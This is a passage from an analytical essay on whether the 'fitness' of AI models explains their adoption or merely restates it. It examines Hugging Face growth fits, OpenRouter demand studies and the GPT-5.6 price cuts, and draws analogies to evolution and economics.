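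## Fitness scores calculated from adoption itself

A count of downloads is easier to mistake for an explanation of them once researchers turn it into a score and call it "fitness" or "utility", because those words suggest a cause.

A score calculated from adoption is harmless if its name makes clear that it measures adoption. The Relative Adoption Metric in Lambert and Brand's *The ATOM Report* (2026) divides an open-weight model's downloads by the number that the tenth most downloaded model of similar size had reached at the same age. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored about 19 a week after release, and few readers would mistake that score for the reason people downloaded the model.

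### "Relative fitness" on Hugging Face

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, wanted to predict which open-weight models would become influential. They counted the fine-tuned models that other developers had built from each base model, and fitted the counts to a formula for the growth of a scientific paper's citations:

$$c(t) = m\left(e^{\lambda\,\Phi\left(\frac{\ln t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)}-1\right)$$

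Here $c(t)$ is the number of fine-tuned models $t$ months after the base model's release, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The parameter $\mu$ determines how soon the growth comes, and $\sigma$ determines how drawn out it is. Bhandari and colleagues call $\lambda$ the "relative fitness" and say it represents the model's "inherent relative influence". The constant $m$ determines the scale, and they set it to 1.

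To find out what $\lambda$ measures, let $t$ become very large. $\Phi$ then approaches 1, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ drop out, and the formula reduces to

$$c(\infty) = e^{\lambda}-1, \quad\text{or}\quad \lambda = \ln\bigl(1+c(\infty)\bigr)$$

Relative fitness is therefore the logarithm of one plus the number of fine-tuned models that the base model will eventually have. A value of 5 means about 147 fine-tuned models, and a value of 6 means about 402. Saying that a base model gained 147 fine-tuned models because its relative fitness was 5 explains nothing, since 5 is the same count on a logarithmic scale. The word "inherent" is misleading because the calculation doesn't use the model's size, licence or accuracy.

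Many of the fitted values are also impossible. Most are close to 1 or lower, but a few reach ten million. OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper large-v3 has a relative fitness of about 528,000, which implies that the number of models fine-tuned from it will eventually be about 229,000 digits long. Much smaller values can also give absurd results. Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a relative fitness of 21.2, which implies an eventual 1.7 billion fine-tuned models, more than two thousand times the total number of models in Bhandari and colleagues' download data.

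Bhandari and colleagues attribute the extreme values to sudden jumps and unusual patterns of growth. Another likely cause is that models still gaining descendants are only at the beginning of their S-curves. Over the first year or two, a curve that soon levels off at a modest total can look almost the same as one that reaches a huge total in the distant future, so the data cannot determine $\lambda$. The fitted $\mu$ for Whisper large-v3 would put the midpoint of its curve more than 10²⁷ years after release. Of the fifty base models with the most fine-tunes, ten have a relative fitness above 30,000, and the fit failed for another ten, including Llama 3.1 8B.

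### The forecast for DeepSeek-R1

Bhandari and colleagues also applied the formula to downloads of R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. From the first 20 days of downloads, they expected the total to reach 1.3 billion within 75 days, or by early April. The data on their project website end on 18 February, so most of that period was still in the future.

R1's downloads fell far short of the 1.3 billion forecast for day 75. A dataset published with *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* lists 5.6 million around 11 March, 50 days after release. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports 10.9 million by 17 September, which still made R1 the most popular model of its kind on the site. Lambert and Brand give 24.8 million for May 2026. The day-75 figure must lie between the March and September totals, so the forecast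 was between 119 and 233 times too high. The forecast was also nearly four times the 339 million downloads that Lambert and Brand had recorded by March 2025 for all the roughly 1,500 leading open models they track.

Part of the error may come from the data. Hugging Face's default "downloads" figure covers only the last 30 days, according to the forum thread *Model download statistics*, so adding up daily readings counts each download up to 30 times. Bhandari and colleagues do not say which figure they used. Even if they made this mistake, it could explain at most a thirtyfold error, and the rest would have to come from the curve.

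### Where the formula came from

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, derived the formula from three assumptions about citations. Researchers are more likely to cite a paper that already has many citations, because they are more likely to come across it. Every paper's novelty fades. Papers also differ in fitness, which multiplies the other two effects. Wang and colleagues thought that everything that makes a paper new and important could not be measured objectively, so they treated fitness as "a collective measure capturing the community's response to a work". This phrase describes fitness more openly than "inherent relative influence" does, since the community responds to a paper largely by citing it. They set $m$ to 30, so a paper with a fitness of 1 eventually receives 51.5 citations.

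The formula gives papers of equal fitness the same eventual citation total by definition. Wang and colleagues took papers with a fitness close to 1 from three journals of very different prestige. In the first few years the papers in *Cell* were ahead and those in *Physical Review B* were behind, but by year 20 the totals had converged. If the fitness values came from those same twenty years of citations, the convergence shows only that the curve fits the data well, not that equally fit papers end up equally successful.

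In their other test, a real one, they fitted the formula to the first five years of citations for physics papers from the 1960s and predicted a range for each paper's citation count in year 30. The actual count fell within the range for 93.5% of papers. Three older growth formulas did much worse, underestimating citations for more than half of the papers by over two standard deviations.

Other researchers disputed this success. Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*, repeated the analysis and got unreasonable parameters for 14.75% of papers, with enormous prediction errors and fitness above 10, which means more than 660,000 eventual citations. They found that the formula predicted long-term citations less well than the short-term count alone. The original team answered in *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014)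 that the errors came from overfitting, where a flexible formula follows the noise in a short record. They wrote that standard methods that penalise extreme values prevent this, and that their formula predicted better than the short-term count even without such methods.

Reia and Fontanari (2021) later tested the formula in *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, using the first ten years of citations to predict the totals of 4,669 physics papers after fifty years. They sorted the papers into four groups by the timing of their citations. The formula beat two rival methods in three of the groups. In the fourth, which contained the 36% of papers that had received most of their citations early, the best prediction was that nobody would ever cite them again. The formula's average error was about 40% for the papers whose citations came latest, which included many of the most cited papers. Their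 citation counts after two years had not set them apart. So the formula has some predictive power, but it is least reliable for the biggest successes, which probably matter most to people forecasting the spread of AI models.

### Utility calculated from market share

Economists also infer the appeal of products from their success when they estimate demand. They assume that each buyer chooses the option with the most *utility*, a number for how much she values it. A product's utility to a particular buyer is its mean utility, $\delta$, plus a random amount for her personal taste. Buying nothing has a mean utility of zero. In the simplest version, the share of potential buyers who choose product $j$ is

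$$s_j = \frac{e^{\delta_j}}{1+\sum_k e^{\delta_k}}$$

where the sum covers all the products on sale. Economists can observe shares but not utilities, so Berry (1994) proposed "inverting" the equation to calculate the utilities that would produce the observed shares. If $s_0$ is the share of potential buyers who buy nothing, the result is

$$\delta_j = \ln s_j - \ln s_0$$

The economist then splits each mean utility into a part that depends on observed features, such as price and quality scores, and an unexplained remainder, usually written $\xi$.

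Suppose that half of all potential customers buy no AI model and the rest choose between three. Suppose also that a study of many products has found that mean utility is roughly 0.03 times a model's benchmark score, minus 0.2 times its price, minus 3. All the numbers here are invented:

| Model | Score | Price | Share | Mean utility | Part due to score and price | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
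| A | 80 | 5 | 30% | −0.51 | −1.60 | 1.09 |
| B | 85 | 2 | 15% | −1.20 | −0.85 | −0.35 |
| C | 70 | 1 | 5% | −2.30 | −1.10 | −1.20 |

Model A's mean utility is ln 0.30 − ln 0.50 = −0.51. Its score and price account for (0.03 × 80) − (0.2 × 5) − 3 = −1.60, which leaves a remainder of 1.09. If the remainders were all zero, A would have had 10% of the market, B 22% and C 17%.

"A outsold B because customers got more utility from it" is circular if the only evidence of utility is the share. A's mean utility is higher than B's by 0.69, the logarithm of 2, because A's share is twice B's. "A outsold B because of its unobserved quality" has the same problem, because unobserved quality is the remainder, the number that makes the equation balance. If A had sold as little as C, its remainder would have been −0.70, and someone could have blamed the low sales on poor unobserved quality.

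The remainder can include speed, reputation, a default position, errors in the data and luck. Alder and Birch are identical models, and a platform tossed a coin to choose which one to promote. Alder ended up with ten million users and Birch with two hundred thousand, so their mean utilities would differ by ln 50, or 3.9. Since they have the same weights and price, the whole difference would go into the remainder, and calling it a difference in quality would be false. With $m$ set to 1 and these user numbers as the eventual totals, the citation formula would give them relative fitnesses of 16.1 and 12.2. The difference is again 3.9, because both methods take the logarithm of adoption.

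Berry's method is not circular as a whole, because calculating utilities is only a step towards estimating how much each feature matters. The same weights for score and price must apply to every product in the study, so an economist cannot adjust them to fit each one. The weight on benchmark scores could turn out to be zero, which would count against the hypothesis that customers choose models for the abilities those benchmarks measure. The estimates also yield predictions that could prove false, such as that A's share would rise from 30% to 39% if its price fell from 5 to 3 and nothing else changed.

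Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, applied the method to 27 weeks of use on OpenRouter. He grouped 53 models into 20 products by developer and type, because the prices of individual models hardly changed. He modeled each product's share using its price, its score in blind comparisons by users, and a few other features. OpenRouter's records don't include customers who went elsewhere, so he assumed that they made up half of the market. If he had assumed a third instead, the utility of every product would have risen by 0.69. The level of utility therefore depends partly on this assumption, but the difference between two products' utilities is the logarithm of the ratio of their shares either way.

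Lisk's equation also has a market share on both sides. He explained each product's overall share partly by its share within its own group, open or closed, to allow for customers who switch more readily within a group than between groups. He recognised that the within-group share comes from the same data he was trying to explain, so he used only the part he could predict from other facts, such as the number of rivals and their scores. This removes the circularity if those facts affect a product's use only through its price and its position in the group, which he had to assume.

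### Forecasting adoption and explaining it

Estimating fitness from adoption is defensible because the estimate can be tested against later adoption. Someone who tosses a coin 100 times and gets 60 heads can estimate a 60% chance of heads. She has inferred the coin's propensity from its results, but this isn't circular, because the next 100 tosses could prove her wrong. In the same way, a researcher can estimate $\lambda$ from a model's first six months, use it to predict the eventual total, and compare the prediction with what happens over the next two years. The forecast for R1 failed, so it was not just a restatement of R1's downloads.

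The defence requires the researcher to fix the score before seeing the adoption it is supposed to predict, so a $\lambda$ fitted to a model's whole history does not qualify. The defence also requires early adoption to help predict later adoption, which it sometimes does. Stegehuis, Litvak and Waltman (2015), in *Predicting the long-term citation impact of recent publications*, found that a physics paper's first-year citations and its journal's past citation record both helped to predict its long-term citations. They predicted a probability for each possible number of citations, which is closer to a propensity than a single total is.

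For AI models, Lambert and Brand's case studies are mixed. GPT-OSS 120B scored about 20 on their metric six months after release, almost the same as in its first week. But MiniMax M2.1 fell from 4.2 after a week to 0.8 after 90 days, while Kimi K2.5 rose from 1.6 to 9.6. Because the scores are based on cumulative downloads, download rates changed even more than the scores did.

Even a reliable forecast may not explain why a model spreads. Early downloads could predict later ones because the model is good, because a high download ranking attracts more people, or because a popular program downloads it automatically. The forecast could be equally accurate in all three cases.

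Alder and Birch show the difference. A researcher who saw only their first two months of use could correctly forecast that Alder would stay far ahead. She might then attribute the lead to greater fitness, although the two models are the same. If the platform made Birch the default instead, a forecast based on Alder's past growth would wrongly predict that Alder would keep its lead, whereas someone who knew that the default position had caused the lead would expect Birch to catch up. Economists face the same problem when they predict the effect of a price cut while holding the remainder constant. The prediction is reasonable if the remainder reflects something lasting, such as speed, but will go wrong if the remainder reflects a default position that is about to end.

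## Measures fixed before release, and how well they predict adoption

A forecast based on early adoption leaves out what attracted those users. A better forecast would use *ex ante measures*, which are measures of an AI system that someone fixes before observing its adoption. If such measures predicted spread well, "it spread because it was fitter" could mean something definite, such as "it spread because it scored higher and cost less".

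### What is really fixed in advance

Candidate measures include benchmark scores, price, speed, openness, the developer's reputation and distribution deals. Some of these depend on adoption more than they appear to.

| Measure | When it is fixed | How adoption can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | When a tester runs the benchmark | Testers are more likely to test popular models |
| Price | On release, for the launch price | Popular open models attract competing sellers |
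| Speed | Only if someone measures it before release | Heavy use slows a service down |
| Openness | On release | Hardly at all |
| Reputation | Before release | It rests partly on the adoption of earlier models |
| Distribution deals | When the companies sign them | Apps may wait to see which models catch on |

Not every model has a benchmark score, the measure that looks safest. Nagle and Yue had prices and usage figures for 264 models on OpenRouter in July 2025, but only 127 of these had scores on all four standard benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Few people used most of the models without scores. A researcher who drops these models removes many of the failures before testing whether scores predict success.

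It matters when a price was recorded, because prices can change after release. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, prices changed from one week to the next in 0.9% of cases for closed models and 10.5% for open models. A closed model's launch price is therefore a good guide to what customers pay later. An open model's current price may partly be a result of its popularity, because more companies offer a popular model and they undercut one another. Popularity can also affect speed, since a provider's computers produce text more slowly when many customers use them at once.

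A developer's reputation can help predict a new model's success, but using it to explain that success raises the question of why the developer's earlier models spread. A developer can remove the effect of its name by first releasing a model under a code name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1.

Distribution deals are part of the selection environment and can strongly affect adoption. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in late August 2025, it subsidised the price and made agreements with coding apps, one of which, Roo Code, offered the model free. Within a week the model had a very large share of OpenRouter's tokens. An observer who knew about the deals could have predicted rapid growth without testing the model. The model may still have been good, and the apps may have chosen it because it was fast and wrote good code.

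### Benchmark scores, price and use

Demirer and colleagues collected prices on OpenRouter from July 2023 and daily usage from January 2025, and checked many of their findings against records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They measured the models' ability with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines eight benchmarks in science, mathematics, programming and other skills. The index covered 49% of the models on OpenRouter, but those models processed 87% of the tokens.

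In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7, but about 90% of tokens went to models that scored 0.6 or less, so customers did not simply want the highest score. The average score of the models people used also varied by task, from 0.51 for programming to 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Google's models led in just over half of the twelve usage categories, while programmers had preferred Anthropic's until Grok Code Fast 1 appeared.

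A model could therefore be the fittest for programming but much less fit for translation. A forecaster cannot predict both results from a general score without also knowing how much each group of customers cares about ability. Translation customers may have had little reason to pay for more ability. They paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimisation (making web pages rank higher in search results).

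Price didn't follow ability closely either. Among 152 models, the index alone accounted for 10% of the variation in price (on a logarithmic scale). Adding openness, the developer, the model's age and two technical features raised this to 59%. At the same score, open models were about 87% cheaper than closed ones.

These regressions explain prices, not adoption. Nagle and Yue ran the corresponding regressions for use, with each model's tokens in July 2025 as the outcome, again on a logarithmic scale:

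| What the equation included | Models | Variation in use accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Price and openness | 264 | 9% |
| Price, openness and four benchmarks | 127 | 36% |
| Price, openness and two LMArena ratings | 98 | 43% |
| All of these | 82 | 43% |

LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its ratings resemble customer choice more closely than test scores do, which may be why they predict adoption at least as well as the four benchmarks.

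Benchmark scores seem to be informative about use, but the table probably overstates how informative they are. Each row covers a different set of models, so part of the jump from 9% to 36% may come from leaving out the models without scores. The last equation has eight predictors for 82 models, so some of its fit will be due to chance. A standard correction for this reduces 43% to 36%. The equations also describe use in a past month, and they would almost certainly do worse at forecasting the use of new models.

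The estimates for single benchmarks are hard to interpret because scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, so a regression cannot reliably separate their effects. For example, with price, openness and the other three benchmarks held constant, a score one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between models) on AIME, a mathematics competition, went with 71% less use. Better mathematical skill is unlikely to reduce use.

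### Dearer, weaker and still chosen

Nagle and Yue also ran a more direct test of the idea that customers choose by price and score. For each week from June to August 2025, they looked for an open model that cost less and scored higher than each closed model in use on OpenRouter. They did this separately for three standard benchmarks and for the LMArena ratings.

On average across the four measures, a cheaper and higher-scoring open model was available for 92% of the closed models, and those closed models processed 79% of all closed-model tokens. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had orders of magnitude more use than Alibaba's Qwen 235B, even though Qwen scored higher on a test of graduate-level science (0.75 to 0.67) and on a programming test (0.52 to 0.46), and cost $0.18 per million input tokens instead of $2.00.

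Nagle and Yue calculated that if everyone had switched to the better and cheaper model, the average price would have fallen by 71% and the average score would have risen by 14%. If the whole market resembled OpenRouter, which they call a very strong assumption, customers could have saved about $25 billion in 2025.

Customers used open models less than closed ones even when price and scores were the same, so price does not explain the result. The estimated gap in use ranged from 63% to 88%, depending on which measures the equation included. Newness does not explain the result either, because open models, at least as a group, were not new to customers.

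Nagle and Yue do not conclude that customers were irrational. Benchmarks may not measure qualities that matter at work, such as reliability, safety and style. A company may have spent months adapting its software to one model's behaviour, or may want an established supplier to hold responsible if something goes wrong. Customers may also be badly informed. Some organisations told Nagle and Yue that they feared a foreign-trained model would leak their data even if it ran on their own computers. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

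Its test for a better model is also fairly lenient, because the replacement only has to score higher on one benchmark at a time. An open model that does better at science questions may write worse code, so a programmer who rejects it isn't making a mistake. Some of the closed models also had closed rivals that were cheaper and scored higher, which suggests habit or inattention rather than a dislike of open models. The Azure records fit this explanation, since Demirer and colleagues found that about half of firms used a single model in any given month and most of the others gave one model over 90% of their use.

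This failure helps answer the tautology objection because it shows that the claim that the fittest models spread can be false. Defining the fitter model as the one that scores higher and costs less makes no mention of adoption, and customers often did not adopt the model that fit this definition. Someone could rescue the claim by saying that customers trusted closed models more. That would be a good explanation if surveys or service records showed greater trust or fewer breakdowns. If the only evidence of trust is that customers stayed, "trust" is just a new name for the part of demand that an economist's equation leaves unexplained.

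### Did customers catch up in 2026?

Perhaps customers simply needed time. If so, price and quality in 2025 should have predicted a move to open models later on.

Even the starting point is uncertain, because studies of the same marketplace, OpenRouter, disagree about the share of tokens that went to open models. Nagle and Yue found a weekly share of between 15% and 30% from May to September 2025. Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that the share stayed below 30%, but their weekly figures rise from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then fall back to 25% by December. Aubakirova and colleagues, who used OpenRouter's own records, report about a third for late 2025. The studies may have treated free use and unidentified models differently.

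Open models' share of use appears to have risen substantially in 2026. A CNBC investigation from July 2026, reported by Forkast, found that Chinese models processed 46% of the tokens that American businesses used on OpenRouter. In 2025, according to Aubakirova and colleagues, open Chinese models averaged 13% of all OpenRouter tokens and reached nearly 30% in their best weeks. These figures don't show how much open models' share grew on OpenRouter, because some Chinese models are closed and American businesses are only one group of customers. On Vercel's gateway, open-weight developers had over a third of tokens in July 2026. Open models had clearly become a large part of both markets.

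They also don't show that customers were responding late to the bargains of 2025, because by mid-2026 the leading open models were new ones, such as DeepSeek's V4 Flash, with their own prices and abilities. Customers may have responded quickly to these models, or begun to care more about price. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) describes customers as "much more interested in price" than before.

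Suppose a forecaster had predicted in August 2025 that open models would gain share because they were cheap and nearly as good as closed ones. The prediction would have looked wrong in December and probably right the following July. To make it testable, the forecaster would have had to specify the month and the size of the rise. The forecaster could also have predicted where the rise would begin, for instance in the uses where open models had the largest advantage in price and score.

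### Features that may follow popularity

The best-looking prediction scores come from a study of models on Hugging Face. Wu and colleagues recorded 31 features of each model, such as its file size, links to research papers and the length of its *model card*, the page that describes the model and how to use it. They called the top 10% by downloads popular and the bottom 80% unpopular, left out the 10% in between, and trained several programs to tell the two groups apart.

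The best program reached an AUC of 0.861 for downloads and 0.848 for likes. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen popular model above a randomly chosen unpopular one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The program's AUC of 0.861 is good, but it found only 44% of the popular models, and 61% of the models it labelled popular were popular. The AUC doesn't mean the program could pick out the next success with 86% accuracy. Leaving out the borderline cases also made the task easier than a real forecast.

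The program did worse when Wu and colleagues tested it on a different group of models from the one they had trained it on. Its AUC was 0.12 to 0.17 lower on average than when they trained and tested it within the same group. For language models, the AUC for downloads fell from 0.861 to 0.664. Some of what the program had learned therefore applied only to one type of model or developer, as dark wings help a moth only on dark bark.

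A more serious problem is that the data don't establish whether the features came before the popularity. Wu and colleagues collected the features and the download counts on the same day, 28 February 2026, when every model was at least six months old. The most informative feature was the length of the model card, and the median was 451 words for popular models and 234 for unpopular ones. A clear description might attract users, but a developer whose model has become popular also has reason to add examples, corrections and answers to common questions. Well-known companies may also write long cards and attract many downloads for separate reasons.

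Several other features could also result from a model's popularity. One is whether anyone has built an online demonstration of the model on Hugging Face, which people are more likely to do for a model they have heard of. Another is whether the model works with additional software, because volunteers may add that support once there is demand. File size and quantization are less likely to have this problem, because the developer normally settles them before uploading the model.

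Popularity also affected which models entered the study. Wu and colleagues kept only models with at least two likes, which removed 93% of the 967,002 that had passed their earlier filters. This was sensible because models with fewer than two likes are hard to rank, but it meant the study didn't test whether the program could recognise models that almost nobody notices, which is the most common outcome for a new model.

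A researcher could deal with much of this by using each model card as it stood at release. Hugging Face keeps a history of changes to a model's files, so she could often recover the early version. If the original length predicted downloads nearly as well as the current length, later editing would not explain the result. If the original length were a much weaker predictor, long cards would mostly be a consequence of success.

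Wu and colleagues say that their results are not causal. Their advice to write fuller model cards is still reasonable, because a fuller card helps people use the model even if it doesn't make the model popular.

### The price cuts of July 2026

A price cut comes closer to an experiment, because it changes one trait of a model while customers, rivals and the model's abilities stay much the same. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes one. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6: Sol (the most capable), Terra (the middle one) and Luna (the cheapest). From 27 July to 14 August, OpenRouter customers could use Terra and Luna at half price.

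OpenAI then cut its own list prices on 30 July, by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna. With both reductions, the price on OpenRouter fell to 40% of the launch price for Terra and 10% for Luna. Sol's price did not change.

Compared with the weeks before the discount, average daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only 11% for Sol. Terra and Luna's combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. About three quarters of that gain came from other companies' models, and the rest came from other OpenAI models. Sol got its own half-price offer on 17 August, and its use jumped at once.

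Sol is a *control*, a comparison case that did not receive the treatment. New models often gain users in their first weeks whatever their price, but Sol came out on the same day as the others and barely grew. Its later jump makes it less likely that the first result was a coincidence.

The comparison is imperfect. Sol may have lost some customers to the discounted Terra and Luna, which would exaggerate the difference. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) also announces faster performance for Sol on the day of the list-price cuts, so Sol did not stay the same. The offer also advertised Terra and Luna, and some customers may have tried them because they noticed them, not because of how much they would save. Finally, OpenAI made the offer when it was under pressure from cheaper Chinese models, so its customers may have been unusually ready to compare prices.

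Even so, the price cuts help explain why price can look unimportant in other data. Aubakirova and colleagues compared models with different prices and found an almost flat relationship, in which a price 10% lower went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. The estimates grow as the things being compared become more alike:

| Comparison | Extra use for each 1% off the price |
|---|---|
| Different models (Aubakirova and colleagues) | 0.05% to 0.07% |
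| Models of equal openness (Nagle and Yue) | 0.6% |
| Models of equal openness and benchmark scores (Nagle and Yue) | 0.9% |
| The same open model from different providers (Demirer and colleagues) | 1.1% |
| Luna before and during the discount, relative to Sol | 1.1% to 1.4% |
| Terra before and during the discount, relative to Sol | 1.8% |

The last two rows are rough calculations from OpenRouter's figures. Luna's figure is a range because its discount was only 50% for the first three days.

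Expensive models are often better, and customers pay for the difference. If a researcher compares a cheap, weak model with an expensive, strong one, the effects of price and quality on adoption partly cancel out. Price can therefore predict adoption poorly, even though cutting any given model's price would help it spread. Similarly, if the best-camouflaged moths were also the slowest to escape, they might survive no better than other moths, even though camouflage protected each of them.

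Speed probably has a smaller effect than price. When Demirer and colleagues compared providers of the same open model, a 10% longer wait for the first token was associated with about 1.3% lower token use. If that relationship held over larger differences, use would be about 19% lower with a five-second wait than with a one-second wait. This somewhat supports the hypothesis that faster customer-service models gain share. But OpenRouter's own software often chooses the provider, partly on price, so some of the difference in use reflects the software's choices rather than customers' choices.

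### Who stayed

The discount on Terra and Luna ended on 14 August, but OpenAI's list-price cuts remained. Customers then paid twice as much as during most of the offer, though still less than at launch. Of the more than 100,000 customers who used the two models during the offer, about 32% used them again in the six days after it ended, and 18% used them at least as heavily as before.

Most of the gain in customers seemed to have disappeared, but token use was 38% higher than during the offer. OpenRouter attributes this mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers. Six days is too short to show whether customers had really left, since a customer who uses a model every other week would count as lost.

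Aubakirova and colleagues followed customers for longer. They grouped each model's users by the month they started and checked how many were active in later months. Most groups shrank quickly. The exceptions included people who began using Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, about 40% of whom were still active five months later. People who started later were less likely to stay.

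They argue that some users had a task no earlier model could do. The first model that could do it fitted the task like Cinderella's glass slipper, so those users built their software around it and stayed. They call these loyal groups the "fingerprints of real technical progress".

This comes close to circular reasoning. Aubakirova and colleagues had no access to the text of users' requests, so they could not check whether the loyal users had such a task. They inferred that the model fit the task because users stayed, then used that fit to explain why they stayed. Users may have stayed for other reasons. People who try a model in its first month may be keener or have bigger projects than those who arrive later, and switching costs could keep them there even if a rival did the job equally well.

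A model can also succeed without loyal users. Gemini 2.0 Flash was one of the most heavily used models on the platform, though no group of its users stayed in large numbers. To make the glass-slipper idea testable, a researcher could list tasks that every existing model fails, check which new model first succeeds at each, and predict that customers with those tasks will stay longer than the model's other early users. If they left just as quickly, that would count against the idea.

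### A clean test

A fair test of an ex ante measure needs a score published before release, a stated market, a later count and a rival predictor. None of these studies has all four. For coding models, it could go as follows:

1. **The score.** A researcher takes every coding model due to appear on a marketplace over the next year, including those from unknown developers. Before each release she runs the model on a fixed benchmark and records its launch price. An equation that she has already fitted to older models turns the two numbers into a forecast, which she publishes.
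2. **The market.** The forecast covers programmers who pay for their own use. It excludes apps that give the model away.
3. **The count.** She compares the forecast with the tokens those programmers use in the third month after release. If she cares more about the number of customers, she has to say so at the start.
4. **The rival.** She makes a second forecast from the third-month use of the developer's previous model, ignoring everything about the new one. A developer with no previous model gets the average for newcomers.

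Comparing a benchmark with a rival forecast matters because almost any sensible forecast will beat guessing. Large developers tend to have high benchmark scores, famous names and many existing customers, so the scores could appear to predict adoption when they mostly reflect the developer's size.

Here are invented results for three models, in billions of tokens:

| Model | Actual use | Forecast from score and price | Forecast from previous model |
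|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Q | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| R | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The forecasts from score and price are wrong by factors of 2, 2 and 1, with a geometric mean of about 1.6. The rival forecasts are wrong by factors of 4, 4 and 1, with a geometric mean of about 2.5. Score and price predicted better, though three models are far too few to rule out luck. If the rival forecasts did as well as those from score and price over several dozen releases, the test would not support the claim that better and cheaper coding models spread further. The researcher should also try combining the two forecasts, since a score might improve a forecast based on reputation even if it predicts less well alone.

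A successful forecast still wouldn't show that customers chose models for their scores, because developers who build strong models may also advertise more. Demirer and colleagues say the ideal way to study how customers switch between models would be to give a random group of users access to a new model. A marketplace could similarly randomize a model's traits, by offering a discount to a random half of its customers, or by showing a random half the model's real name and the rest a code name. If customers used the model equally under both names, the developer's reputation would not explain why so many of them kept paying more for models with lower scores.

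## Whether AI fitness is only human choice under another name

Experiments that randomise a model's price or name would show why customers choose it. A sceptic could reply that they would also show how little "fitness" adds, because an AI system has no fitness apart from people's choices. The argument runs:

1. AI systems spread because people choose them.
2. For an AI system, to be fit is to be chosen.
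3. So "the fittest AI systems spread" says only that the systems people choose are the ones people choose.

The first premise is a factual claim, and it is only roughly true. Many people use a model because an employer or a phone maker picked it for them, and some programs download models automatically. The second premise is a definition with two possible meanings. If "chosen" means how many times people actually chose a system, fitness is realised fitness again and the conclusion is empty. If it means "likely to be chosen by these buyers", fitness is a propensity and the conclusion no longer follows. A model that buyers would probably choose can still fail through bad luck, or because its developer withdraws it.

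The same argument would apply to the peppered moth. Dark moths spread in sooty woods because birds ate the pale ones, so a sceptic could say that a moth's fitness is only birds' choice under another name. But Tutt's hypothesis about soot and camouflage was still informative, since birds might have chosen moths by size or smell, or not chosen at all. The birds' choices were the mechanism of selection, and naturalists still had to find out what the birds were responding to.

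Unlike birds, human buyers have reasons and often know what they want. This might help the sceptic, because it can make "people wanted it" sound like a complete explanation of why a product spread.

### Preference and choice in economics

Economists have had almost the same argument about preferences. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed that they study what people buy instead of speculating about how much satisfaction people get from goods. A shopper who buys A when she could have had B has *revealed* a preference for A. On the strictest version of this view, a preference is just a pattern of choices, so saying that she bought A because she preferred it explains nothing. Amartya Sen complained in 1977 that such definitions make people seem to pursue their own interests whatever they do.

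Even the strict version rules something out, because it requires choices to be consistent. A company is inconsistent if it buys model A in May and model B in June when the prices and the models on offer are the same. But an economist can usually defend the theory by saying that the company's tastes changed, and consistency wouldn't explain why the company wanted A in the first place.

A better reply is to measure preferences separately from purchases. A researcher can survey customers before a model goes on sale, or use blind comparisons like LMArena's. The claim that companies buy the models whose answers people prefer in blind comparisons could then be false, and the demand data from OpenRouter suggest that it often is.

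A vote in a blind comparison is also a choice, as a sceptic may object, but an explanation is circular only if the same choices serve as both cause and effect. Votes on answers from unnamed models and a company's spending over the next year are different choices, so the votes can fail to predict the spending. They may well do so, since a voter judges one answer in a minute or two and a customer uses the model for months.

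### What breeders choose and what they get

Animal and plant breeding is an obvious test of whether human choice makes a selection claim trivial. In *artificial selection*, people decide which variants reproduce. Breeders had written about selection since the eighteenth century, but Darwin was the one who divided it into two kinds, according to *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"* (Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández, 2026). In *methodical selection*, a breeder has a definite aim, such as a pigeon with a longer tail. In *unconscious selection*, people change a breed without meaning to.

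One of Darwin's examples of unconscious selection in the *Origin* concerns two flocks of Leicester sheep. Their owners, Mr Buckley and Mr Burgess, had started from the same stock and kept it pure for more than fifty years. Neither wanted to alter the breed. Each presumably bred from the sheep he thought best, but the flocks ended up looking like two different varieties.

As Alvarez Tostado Reyes and colleagues explain, Darwin also argued in his 1868 book on domestication that a breeder who preserves the traits she cares about indirectly preserves others, including useless ones. Over many generations, these unsought traits can change a breed. For this reason, Darwin thought unconscious selection might have done more than methodical selection to shape domestic animals.

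Breeders' criteria can be known before the lambs are born. Suppose a farmer writes down that she will breed from the sheep with the heaviest fleeces. "Sheep with heavy fleeces will leave more lambs on this farm" could still be false, because those sheep might be less fertile, or the farmer might have a soft spot for a scruffy old ewe. Her choice also doesn't guarantee that the flock will change. Breeders estimate the change with a simple equation:

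$$R = h^2 S$$

$S$ is the difference between the chosen parents' average and the flock's average. $R$ is the resulting change in the next generation's average, and $h^2$, the *heritability*, is the fraction of the parents' advantage that their offspring inherit. If the flock averages 4 kg of wool, the chosen parents average 5 kg and the heritability is 0.4, the next generation should average 4.4 kg. If the heavy fleeces came entirely from better grass, the heritability is zero and the next generation will average 4 kg, however strictly the farmer chooses.

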